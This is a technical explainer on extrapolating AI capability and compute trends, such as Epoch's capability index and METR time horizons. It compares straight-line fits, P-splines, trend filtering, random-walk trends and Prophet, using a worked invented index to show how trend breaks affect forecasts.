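# Extrapolating AI capability and compute trends with flexible trend models, and what trend breaks do to the forecasts

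## The data series and the straight-line forecast

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a line or curve to its past values and continuing it beyond the last observation. In artificial intelligence, forecasters apply it to test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and the amount of computation used to train them, mostly looking a few months or years ahead. The simplest version fits one straight line and assumes that progress will continue at its past rate. Flexible trend models (splines, penalised regressions, random-walk trends) let the rate change over time, so they need an assumption about how much it will change after the data end. Researchers still have to show that this flexibility improves forecasts and not just the fit to past data.

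### Four series

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which an AI model earns a score between 0% and 100%. Over time, the scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. A transformation called the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, straightens such a curve. One logit unit is the step from 50% to 73%, and also the step from 95% to 98%. The transformation works less well at the two ends because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out, guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test and mistakes in the questions can hold the best possible score below 100%.

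The bigger problem is that once benchmark scores reach their ceiling, a forecaster has nothing more to extrapolate. By late November 2026, the best score was 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Both figures come from *GPT-5.2*, a model page kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

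The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into a single number per model. Its core, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, is a logistic curve for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together, then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

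The ECI rises roughly linearly over time when measured in plain index points. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found a linear rise even though the fit does not use release dates and so does not force progress to look steady. The result does depend on the logistic curve used in the fit, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. For example, GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points in the data of 1 September 2026 and 155 in late November.

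Single benchmarks make such short series because of their steepness $\alpha_b$. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. At a frontier pace of 14 points a year, this useful range lasts eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

The time horizon comes from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR has people complete the tasks against the clock (or has a researcher estimate the time), runs each model on each task about eight times, and fits

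$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ is the same logistic curve, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Horizons grow by multiplication, which makes the series roughly straight on a logarithmic scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

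In early 2026 the suite held about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

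Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Analysts usually have to estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. The values span many powers of ten and lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though the slope has changed several times. Data are scarcest for the models that forecasters care about most. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement of the ECI noted how little compute data exists for closed models, especially recent ones.

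### The frontier series

Weaker models are of little use for forecasting the best available system, so a frontier series includes a model only if it beat every earlier one. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the running maximum over 26 models that METR evaluated.

The remaining series is short, often with 10 to 30 points. In the ECI data of 1 September 2026 that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis, only 18 models from GPT-4 onwards set an overall record. The records also come at irregular intervals. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months by Epoch AI's count.

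Keeping only the maxima also creates a statistical problem. Every score contains measurement error, and a model can enter the series because its error happened to be favourable. GPT-5 Pro exceeded GPT-5's record ECI score by only 0.29 points, and the 90% interval around its own score runs from 148.9 to 152.5, so it is unclear whether it belongs in the series.

### From a slope to a doubling time

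The slope of a series on a logarithmic scale gives its doubling time. If the natural logarithm of a quantity rises by *g* a year, the quantity doubles every ln 2/*g* years, or 8.32/*g* months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, in the units they used before the ECI was rescaled, and that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rose by 3.69 for each unit. Multiplying these gives *g* = 2.03 a year, so the time horizon grows by a factor of e^2.03 ≈ 7.6 a year and doubles every (12 ln 2)/2.03 ≈ 4.1 months. (The paper gives "around 5 months" in its main text and about 4 in the footnote with this calculation.) The 95% interval on the frontier's slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months, without allowing for error in the factor 3.69.

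ECI points allow a rougher check. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a doubling time of 3.6 months from The Information's coverage of the November update. That is 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, a year.

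### The baseline

The forecast that every flexible model has to beat is a straight line,

$$y = a + bt$$

where *y* is the series on its chosen scale, *t* the date, *b* the slope and *a* the level at *t* = 0. Least squares picks the *a* and *b* that make the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The solution is

$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}, \qquad a = \bar y - b\,\bar t$$

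with bars for averages. Points near either end of the period pull hardest on the slope, because they lie furthest from the average date. To forecast at a lead time *h*, meaning a distance *h* past the last observation at time *T*, one reads off *a* + *b*(*T* + *h*).

Epoch AI publishes a forecast of this kind. It fits a line to 13 record-setting "reasoning" models, those trained to work through a problem at length before answering, from September 2024 to June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Epoch calculates the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around it. The interval widens only from 8 points at the last record to 10 points almost seven months later, because the calculation covers uncertainty about what the slope has been but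 not the possibility that it changes after June 2026.

The straight-line forecast has been fairly accurate so far. By late November the best ECI score was 173, while the forecast was about 168.5, with an interval of roughly 165 to 175. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is real, because Epoch re-estimated the whole index in the meantime.

Longer-range forecasts are very uncertain even if the slope stays constant. Ho and colleagues extended their line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive and note that it leaves out whatever drives the trend.

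A common variant keeps the slope but starts from the latest value:

$$\hat y(T+h) = y_T + b\,h$$

A forecast that starts from the newest point and keeps the fitted slope differs from the fitted line by the same amount at every lead time. That amount is the last residual, the distance between the newest point and the line. In Epoch's data the newest record, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is only half a point above the line, so it makes little difference whether the forecast starts from the point or the line. GPT-5 Pro is about two points below the line, which equals nearly two months of progress.

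Starting from the latest value is better if the series has moved to a new level, but if the residual is measurement error, it carries that error into every forecast. Measurement error is a concern for time horizons because the strongest model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where there are few tasks to constrain its curve. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. With a doubling time of four months, that choice moves the starting point by about three months of growth.

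### Changes of slope and jumps in level

A trend break is a sudden lasting change in a series, and it comes in two basic forms. With a break at time τ, a change of slope looks like

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

and a jump in level like

$$y = a + bt + d \quad \text{for } t \ge \tau$$

with the last term absent before τ. After a jump, the old line is wrong by *d* for ever. After a change of slope, its error starts at zero and grows by *c* every year. Restarting from the latest value cures the jump completely. It removes only the part of a slope change that has already built up, and the error begins to grow again from there.

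Just after a break in a frontier series, a jump in level is hard to distinguish from a change in slope. A single record 4 points above the line could reflect a jump of 4 points, a steeper slope that began some months earlier, or a lucky measurement. A jump and a slope change can also occur together. In Epoch's two ECI lines for 2024, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models and climbs more than twice as fast.

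Real series mix breaks with noise, so an invented index makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The index starts at 100 and has a reading every quarter for four years, 17 readings in all. It rises 8 points a year for three years, to 124, and 15 points in the fourth, to 139. Its slope changes once, at the end of year three, and it has no noise or jumps.

Least squares through all 17 readings gives *y* = 98.6 + 9.2*t*. The slope of 9.2 points a year matches neither of the index's actual rates, 8 and then 15. It is much closer to 8 because twelve of the sixteen quarterly steps come from the slow period. At the end of year four the line is at 135.4, already 3.6 points too low. For the end of year five it gives 144.6, while the variant that starts from the latest value gives 148.2. Both forecasts will be too low if the index keeps rising at 15 points a year, which would take it to 154. If the slope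 drops back to 8, the index will reach 147, and the variant will be 1.2 points too high.

### Measuring the errors

In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to fit it. The usual yardstick is the root mean square error (RMSE),

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2}$$

which has the units of the series and weights large misses heavily. For the line through the invented index it is 1.5 points. A curve with enough parameters can push it to zero on any data, noise included. When a model matches accidents of the past in a way that makes its forecasts worse, it is overfitting.

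METR's standard curve-fitting method estimates a separate steepness β for each AI model. METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the success rates on the missing family. A simpler version with one steepness for all models predicted these rates best, evidently because the separate values picked up more noise than signal.

Information criteria try to allow for this without holding any data back. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors, *n* points, *k* estimated parameters and a sum of squared residuals RSS, the Akaike (AIC) and Bayesian (BIC) criteria are, up to a constant,

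$$\text{AIC} = n\ln(\text{RSS}/n) + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k\ln n$$

and lower is better. The last term is a penalty for extra parameters: adding one improves the criterion only if it shrinks the residuals by enough. With the 18 records of the ECI frontier, one more parameter has to cut RSS by at least 10.5% to lower the AIC and by 15% to lower the BIC. A break at an unknown date adds two, the new slope and the date. Even that count is too lenient, because a search over many possible dates has many chances to find one that suits the noise.

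Both criteria still use only past data. A backtest comes closer to the forecaster's real position by fitting the model to the data up to some earlier date, forecasting what followed, and scoring the errors, usually by RMSE at each lead time. In the invented index, a line fitted to the first three years has an in-sample RMSE of zero. Its forecasts for the four quarters of year four miss by 1.75, 3.5, 5.25 and 7 points, an RMSE of 4.8. More careful analysis of the first three years would not have prevented these errors, because those readings contain no sign of the break.

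## How splines and penalised regressions fit the past and continue beyond it

A straight line can bend if it gets a hinge term for each date at which its slope may change:

$$y = a + bt + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \max(0,\; t - \tau_k)$$

The dates $\tau_k$ are the knots, and each coefficient $c_k$ is the change of slope at its knot, as in the formula for a single break. The slope at any date is *b* plus the coefficients of all earlier knots, so a forecast continues with a slope of *b* plus all the coefficients.

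Least squares can fit this curve like any other regression, but the knots are hard to choose. If every interior reading of the invented index gets a knot, the model has 17 parameters for 17 readings and reproduces them exactly, whatever their values. Placing a few knots by hand avoids this, but the forecast then depends heavily on the position of the last knot, because the readings after it mostly determine the final slope. Penalised regression keeps the many knots but adds a penalty for large coefficients to the squared error it minimises.

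### One knot under two penalties

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see with a single knot, placed at the end of year three of the invented index, where its slope really does change from 8 to 15 points a year. For any trial value *c* of the slope change, refit *a* and *b*. The sum of squared residuals is then

$$\text{RSS}(c) = \text{RSS}_{\min} + S\,(c - \hat c)^2$$

where $\hat c$ is the least-squares slope change, here exactly 7. The quantity *S* measures how much of the hinge a straight line cannot imitate. To get it, regress max(0, *t* − τ) on a constant and *t*, and add up the squared residuals. For this knot and these 17 readings, *S* = 0.757.

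A squared penalty adds λ*c*² to the criterion. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{S}{S+\lambda}\,\hat c$$

so every slope change shrinks by the same proportion. With λ = *S* the change of 7 becomes 3.5. The early slope rises slightly to compensate, the final slope is 12.1 points a year, and the forecast for the end of year five is 149.3, halfway between the straight line's 144.6 and the 154 that the new rate would give.

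An absolute-value penalty adds λ|*c*| instead, and the solution becomes

$$c = \text{sign}(\hat c)\,\max\!\left(0,\; |\hat c| - \frac{\lambda}{2S}\right)$$

This subtracts a fixed amount from every slope change and sets the small ones to zero. With λ = 5.3 the amount is 3.5, so the change of 7 again becomes 3.5. The two penalties part company at other sizes. A least-squares change of 3 points a year would become 1.5 under the squared penalty and vanish under the absolute one. A change of 20 would become 10 and 16.5. (Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error. The shrinkage factor is then *S*/(*S* + 2λ) and the fixed amount λ/*S*.)

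The precision of the estimated slope change also depends on *S*. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of $\hat c$ is σ/√*S*. *S* is 1.61 for a knot in the middle of the four years, 0.757 for a knot one year before the end, 0.20 for one six months before and 0.05 for one a quarter before. A squared penalty with λ = 0.757 therefore keeps 68% of a bend in the middle of the series but only 6% of one that began a quarter before the end. This is awkward for a forecaster, because the newest bend matters most, but it is hard to call a mistake, since with noise of one point per reading the standard error of that slope change is 4.5 points a year.

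### From hinges to P-splines and smoothing splines

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at knots. The hinge model is a spline of degree 1, and replacing each hinge with its cube gives a cubic spline. However, hinge terms all keep growing until the end of the series, so neighbouring terms look nearly alike, which can make the computation unstable.

Most software therefore builds the same curves from B-splines, which are bumps that are zero outside a short stretch of time. A B-spline of degree 1 is a triangle that rises from one knot to the next and falls back to zero at the one after. A cubic B-spline consists of four cubic pieces. The fitted curve is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps, and with triangles the weight $a_j$ is simply the height of the curve at the *j*th knot. If the knots are a distance *h* apart, the change of slope at a knot is the second difference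 of the weights divided by *h*:

$$\frac{a_{j+1} - 2a_j + a_{j-1}}{h}$$

Eilers and Marx (1996), in *Flexible Smoothing with B-splines and Penalties*, proposed using more B-splines than the data can support and penalising the differences between neighbouring weights. They called the result a P-spline. It minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j a_j B_j(t_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (\Delta^d a_j)^2$$

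where $\Delta^d$ means taking differences *d* times. With *d* = 1 the penalty falls on changes of level, with *d* = 2 on changes of slope. Once there are plenty of knots, their number hardly matters, because the penalty controls the smoothness. In *Twenty years of P-splines*, Eilers, Marx and Durbán (2015) fit 43 B-splines to 10 data points without difficulty.

The smoothing spline is an older relative. Among all smooth curves *m*(*t*), it is the one that minimises

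$$\sum_i \big(y_i - m(t_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int m''(t)^2\, dt$$

The second derivative *m*″ is the rate at which the slope changes, so the integral adds up the squared bending over the whole period. In the textbook chapter *Splines*, Shalizi (2024) explains that the solution always consists of cubic pieces with a knot at every data point. The curve approaches the least-squares straight line as λ grows, and passes through every point as λ shrinks to zero. Eilers and Marx show that a P-spline with second differences closely approximates this curve.

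λ itself is hard to interpret, since its size depends on the units and the spacing of the knots. A more readable measure of flexibility is the effective degrees of freedom. Raise one reading slightly, refit, and note what fraction of the increase the fitted value at that date takes up. The sum of these fractions over all readings is

$$\text{ED} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}$$

A straight line has 2 effective degrees of freedom, and a curve through all *n* points has *n*. The one-knot model with a squared penalty has 2 + *S*/(*S* + λ). When λ = *S*, the penalty halves the estimated slope change, so the slope change counts as half a parameter and the total is 2.5.

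### A spread-out bend or a few kinks

With many knots, the choice between a squared and an absolute-value penalty also affects where the bend goes. A squared penalty is 49 for one slope change of 7 but only 7 in total for seven changes of 1, so spreading the bend out reduces the penalty. An absolute-value penalty is 7 in both cases, so spreading the bend out doesn't reduce it, and most of the coefficients end up at exactly zero.

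*ℓ1 Trend Filtering* (Kim, Koh and colleagues, 2009) proposed the absolute-value penalty as an alternative to the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which penalises squared second differences. Economists use the Hodrick–Prescott filter to separate trends from business cycles. The trend estimated by ℓ1 trend filtering consists of straight segments joined at kinks. A single optimisation determines the number of kinks, their dates and the slopes between them.

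Both methods can fit the invented index with triangular B-splines at the quarterly readings. The P-spline with second differences and λ = 10 ends with a slope of 14.1 points a year, and the trend filter with λ = 5 ends at 14.0. Both forecast 152.5 for the end of year five, but they fit the past differently. The P-spline's slope begins to rise around the end of year two, a year before the real break, and keeps rising until the last quarter. No single knot adds more than 1.4 points a year to the slope. The trend filter has only two kinks, one of 1.5 points a year at 2.75 years and one of 4.4 at 3 years.

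Neither method recovers the full change of 7. Eilers and colleagues say the absolute-value penalty "selects and shrinks", and they report sharper jumps when they penalise the number of non-zero terms, regardless of the terms' size. This amounts to searching for the best break dates and scoring them with a criterion like the AIC or BIC.

The date of a kink can also be wrong, which would mislead anyone looking for an event that caused it. For λ between about 30 and 52, the trend filter places a single kink in the invented index at 2.5 years, half a year too early, even though the data contain no noise. (Above 52 the fit is a straight line.) This happens because the penalty shrinks the bend, and a small bend reduces the squared error more if it comes earlier.

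With enough data, the trend filter does have an advantage at sharp breaks. Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 readings with eight changes of slope. With λ set to give seven kinks, the trend filter came closer to the true trend than a Hodrick–Prescott filter with the same residual error, especially around the breaks. They also tried both filters on 2,000 daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, whose true trend is unknown, and declined to call either better. The choice there depends on whether one believes the underlying trend consists of straight segments.

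Tibshirani (2014), in *Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering*, showed that if the total amount of slope change in the true curve is bounded, the trend filter approaches that curve at the best rate any method can guarantee, while smoothing splines do not. This result applies to large samples and concerns the curve inside the data. For short series, his formula for the effective degrees of freedom of a trend filter with straight segments is more useful. They equal the expected number of kinks plus 2, the same as for a least-squares fit with that many kinks at dates fixed in advance. An ordinary search over break dates uses more degrees of freedom, but in the trend filter the shrinkage of the slope changes offsets this increase.

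### Choosing λ

The forecast depends strongly on λ. On the invented index, the P-spline with λ = 10 has about 4.5 effective degrees of freedom and forecasts 152.5 for the end of year five. With λ = 100 it has about 2.9 and forecasts 148.4.

In-sample fit cannot settle the matter, because it always favours λ = 0. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one reading, fits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing reading, and repeats this for all of them. For a squared penalty it takes only one fit, since the prediction error for a left-out reading equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − $h_{ii}$, where $h_{ii}$ is its own term in the sum for ED. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces these individual terms by their average and minimises

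$$\text{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{n\,\text{RSS}(\lambda)}{(n - \text{ED})^2}$$

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead treats the slope changes as random draws with a common variance $\sigma_c^2$, which means reading the penalty as a prior. λ is then the ratio of noise variance to slope-change variance, $\sigma^2/\sigma_c^2$. REML picks the variances that make the data most probable, after setting aside the part of the data that the unpenalised straight line fits.

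These methods work well when the data contain many bends from which to learn how large a typical bend is. A frontier series of 15 records may contain one. In the one-knot model the algebra is simple enough to show what happens. Let *t* be the least-squares slope change divided by its estimated standard error. Both GCV and REML then keep the same fraction of the slope change:

$$\frac{S}{S+\lambda} = 1 - \frac{1}{t^2} \quad \text{if } |t| > 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

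Suppose each reading of the index had noise of 2 points, and the index's slope rose by 4 points a year at the end of year three. The standard error of the slope change would be 2.3, so *t* would be about 1.7 on average, and at that value both methods would keep 67% of the change. But *t* varies by about 1 from sample to sample. If the noise lowers it to 0.7, both methods choose an infinite λ and forecast with a straight line. If the noise raises it to 2.7, it also inflates the estimated slope change to 6.3, and both methods keep 87% of that, adding 5.5 points a year to the slope. Both methods would remove the real break completely in roughly a quarter of such samples.

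The choice of λ can remain imprecise even with more data. Eilers and Marx smooth 133 measurements of head acceleration from simulated motorcycle crashes. The cross-validated error stays within 3% of its minimum between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, while the effective degrees of freedom fall from 15 to 9. The resulting curves would look much alike within the range of the data, but their slopes at the last point, on which a forecast depends, can differ a good deal more.

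GCV also has a small chance of failing badly by picking a λ close to zero, which produces a curve that fits the noise. *Behavior near zero of the distribution of GCV smoothing parameter estimates* (Wahba and Wang, 1995) derives an upper limit on the probability of this failure. The limit falls exponentially as the sample grows, so it is much less reassuring with 15 points than with hundreds.

*Smoothing parameter selection in two frameworks for penalized splines* reviews the theory for smoothing splines and finds that whether REML is safer than cross-validation depends on the true curve. If the curve is the outcome of a random process of the assumed kind, likelihood-based choices of λ, such as REML's, vary less than cross-validated ones. If it is a fixed smooth function, likelihood-based choices are worse in large samples. An AI frontier series offers little evidence about which description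 fits.

Eilers and colleagues warn that cross-validation and the AIC assume independent errors, so when the errors in a time series are correlated, the fitted curve can follow them as if they were trend and come out far too flexible. The errors in a frontier series may well be correlated, since successive models are tested on the same benchmarks and Epoch estimates all ECI scores together.

Leave-one-out cross-validation also mostly measures how well a model fills gaps, not how well it forecasts. Nearly all of the left-out readings have neighbours on both sides, whereas a forecast has readings on only one side. With so few points, it is sensible to report forecasts for several values of λ, or to choose λ beforehand from a judgement about how much slopes change and then check it with a backtest.

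### Past the last observation

After the last reading there is no more squared error to reduce, and the form of the model alone decides where the curve goes.

A smoothing spline continues as a straight line beyond the data, because any curvature there would add to the penalty without improving the fit. A natural cubic spline does the same because it is required to be straight beyond the outermost knots. SAS's *Shared Concepts and Topics* notes that this requirement removes four degrees of freedom. A natural cubic spline through all 17 readings of the invented index has a slope of 14.96 points a year at the last reading and reaches 154.0 at the end of year five.

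Without a penalty on its curvature, a cubic can keep bending beyond the data. The least-squares cubic through the 17 readings fits the past closely, with an RMSE of 0.33 points against 1.5 for the straight line. It is rising at 17.6 points a year at the end of year four and at 27 a year later. It forecasts 194 for the end of year six, whereas the index would reach only 169 if it kept rising at its latest rate. Raising the final reading by one point adds 5.7 points to the cubic's year-six forecast, compared with 0.4 for the straight line. The last piece of an unpenalised cubic spline with several knots can be even less stable, because it is fitted to fewer readings.

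For P-splines, Currie, Durban and Eilers (2004), in *Smoothing and forecasting mortality rates*, worked out the rule. They extend the B-splines into the future, treat the future readings as missing, and estimate all the weights together. The future weights affect only the penalty, and they can reduce their share of it to zero by making every new difference of order *d* equal to zero. This gives

- for *d* = 1, $a_{j+1} = a_j$, which continues the last level,
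- for *d* = 2, $a_{j+1} = 2a_j - a_{j-1}$, which continues the last slope,
- for *d* = 3, $a_{j+1} = 3a_j - 3a_{j-1} + a_{j-2}$, which continues a quadratic curve.

Adding the future weights does not alter the fit to the past. For the invented index, the last two weights of the second-order P-spline with λ = 10 are 134.87 and 138.39. The next weight is 2 × 138.39 − 134.87 = 141.91, and each later quarter adds the same 3.52 points.

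| Method | Slope just after the last reading | Forecast, end of year five | Forecast, end of year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.2 | 144.6 | 153.8 |
| P-spline, first order, λ = 1 | 0 | 136.7 | 136.7 |
| P-spline, second order, λ = 100 | 11.4 | 148.4 | 159.9 |
| P-spline, second order, λ = 10 | 14.1 | 152.5 | 166.5 |
| Trend filter, λ = 5 | 14.0 | 152.5 | 166.5 |
| P-spline, third order, very large λ | 13.0 | 151.7 | 167.5 |
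| Natural cubic spline through every reading | 15.0 | 154.0 | 168.9 |
| Single cubic, no penalty | 17.6 | 161.2 | 194.1 |

The index would reach 154 and then 169 at its latest rate, or 147 and then 155 at its old rate. The first-order P-spline is unsuitable for a rising series, since its forecast starts below the last reading of 139 and stays below it. The third-order P-spline looks harmless at these lead times, but its slope would increase indefinitely, by 1.9 points a year every year.

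The trend filter forecasts by continuing its last straight segment. Kim and colleagues also show that if the next reading falls within a certain interval around the forecast, the new fit is the old one with its last segment extended, so the forecast doesn't change. Only a reading outside the interval changes the fit. A P-spline's forecast, by contrast, shifts slightly with every new reading that differs from it.

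Statisticians have disagreed about how well P-splines extrapolate. *On semiparametric regression with O'Sullivan penalised splines* (2007) reports that P-splines tend to depart from the natural boundary behaviour of smoothing splines and that higher-order penalties can extrapolate erratically. It favours a penalty based on derivatives. Eilers and colleagues answered with a small study, which they say casts severe doubt on the criticism. The disagreement matters little here for second-order penalties, because the user must choose λ with either kind of penalty, and that choice moves the year-five forecast on the invented index by several points.

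The order of the penalty matters more. Currie and colleagues fitted death rates at age 65 among British men with life insurance from 1947 to 1999 and extrapolated them to 2050. Penalties of order 1, 2 and 3 gave indistinguishable coefficients within the data but dramatically different ones beyond it. Currie and colleagues therefore treat the choice of order as a statement about the future, where order 1 means constant mortality, order 2 means improvement at a constant rate, and order 3 means accelerating improvement. They chose order 2. *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements* (2013) also used order 2 and found that it gave the best results in retrospective forecasts.

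Currie and colleagues also ran a backtest. They fitted a model with a second-order penalty to the years 1947 to 1974 and forecast the next 25. Mortality then fell sharply, and the forecasts for ages over 50 were generally too high, though the observed rates stayed within the 95% intervals. Even with hindsight, the authors found it hard to see how anyone could have predicted the fall from the earlier data. A third-order penalty would have matched the later rates at age 65 very well, but they rejected it because it projected accelerating improvement, which over fifty years led to death rates they found implausible.

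## Priors on how the trend will change

The penalised fits all continue past the last data point at a fixed slope, without giving a range for how much that slope may change. A forecaster can get that range from a probability distribution over future slope changes, and every penalty already implies one.

### A penalty is a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data given a curve by the prior probability of that curve. Suppose the readings have independent normal noise with variance σ², and the prior for each slope change $c_k$ is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_c^2$. Taking the logarithm of the product, multiplying by −2σ² and dropping constants leaves

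$$\text{RSS} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_c^2}\sum_k c_k^2$$

This is the squared-penalty criterion, with λ equal to the variance ratio that REML estimates, so the penalised fit is the most probable curve under that prior. The absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. With density exp(−|*c*|/κ)/2κ, the same steps give

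$$\text{RSS} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\kappa}\sum_k |c_k|$$

Under this interpretation, a forecaster can choose λ according to how much they expect the slope to change. If each reading of the invented index had noise of 1 point, setting λ = 10 in the P-spline would correspond to a belief that the slope, measured in points per year, changes by about 1.26 each quarter and 2.5 over a full year. With λ = 100, the changes would be about 0.4 and 0.8.

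The two priors differ most in the probability they assign to a sudden break. The index's slope rises by 7 points a year at a single reading. A change at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 30 million under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.26, and about 1 in 2,500 under a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation.

A Laplace prior doesn't describe long straight stretches with an occasional kink. The trend filter's estimated slope changes are exactly zero at some knots only because the estimate is the single most probable curve. Draws from a Laplace distribution are never exactly zero, so futures simulated from this prior would have a small slope change at every knot. To produce straight stretches, a prior must give "no change" a positive probability.

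Wahba showed in 1978 that the smoothing spline has a prior of the same kind. In the notation of Cox and Koh, adapted to a straight line, it is

$$f(t) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 t + \sqrt{q}\,Z(t)$$

where *Z* is an integrated random walk: the slope wanders by independent normal steps in continuous time, and *Z* accumulates the result. The prior treats all straight lines as equally plausible beforehand, *q* is the variance of the slope change over one unit of time, and λ = σ²/*q*. Cox and Koh use this form to test whether a straight line is enough, which amounts to testing *q* = 0. The random steps average zero, so the best guess for any future slope is the present one.

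### A slope that takes random steps

The local linear trend applies this idea to regularly spaced readings and adds random steps in the level:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \beta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \zeta_t$$

Here μ is the level, β the slope per period, ε the measurement noise, η a step in level and ζ a step in slope. Without the level steps, the model gives the same forecasts as a second-order P-spline with knots at the readings.

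The model gives a forecast variance as well. Let *q* be the variance of each slope step and *h* the lead time in periods. A slope step with *k* periods left to act moves the final level by *k* times its size, which multiplies its variance by *k*². The steps are independent, so their variances add:

$$q\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} k^2 = q\,\frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6} \approx \frac{q h^3}{3}$$

Doubling a long lead time therefore multiplies this part of the variance by about eight and the standard deviation by about 2.8. The other sources add variance more slowly, with level steps adding it in proportion to *h* and uncertainty about the current slope in proportion to *h*².

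For the invented index with noise of 1 point per reading and λ = 10, the current slope has a standard error of about 2 points a year. The 90% interval for the trend runs from 147.9 to 157.1 at the end of year five and from 156.8 to 176.2 a year later. Both intervals narrowly exclude a full return to the old rate of 8 points a year, which would put the index at 147 and then 155. Future changes in slope contribute 18% of the forecast variance one year ahead, 40% at two years and 54% at three.

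Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 ignores future slope changes, and the same formula shows how much this narrows it. If the ECI's slope, in points per year, typically changes by 3 over a year, accounting for such changes would widen the 90% interval only from 10 points to 10.3 at a lead time of almost seven months. At three years, slope changes alone would create a 90% range of 15 points either way, or about a year of progress.

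A normal random walk poorly describes a series whose slope stays constant for years and then nearly doubles. McKenzie and Gardner argue in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* that a random-walk slope handles smooth change very well but occasional sudden change less well.

### Prophet: the future changes as often as the past

Facebook developed the forecasting software Prophet for business data, such as the number of events its users create each day. Prophet's linear trend is the hinge model with many candidate dates for a slope change, called changepoints, and a Laplace prior on the size of each change (Taylor and Letham, 2017, *Forecasting at Scale*).

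The central forecast keeps the last slope. For the interval, Prophet simulates futures in which slopes go on changing. If the history has *T* periods and *S* candidate changepoints with estimated changes $\delta_j$, the change in each future period is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - S/T \\ \text{a draw from Laplace}(0, \bar\delta) & \text{with probability } S/T \end{cases} \qquad \bar\delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|\delta_j|$$

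Taylor and Letham call it a fairly strong assumption that trend changes will keep their past frequency and size, and they don't expect the forecast intervals to have exact coverage. They still find the intervals useful as a warning of overfitting, because a trend flexible enough to follow past noise produces very wide intervals when projected forward.

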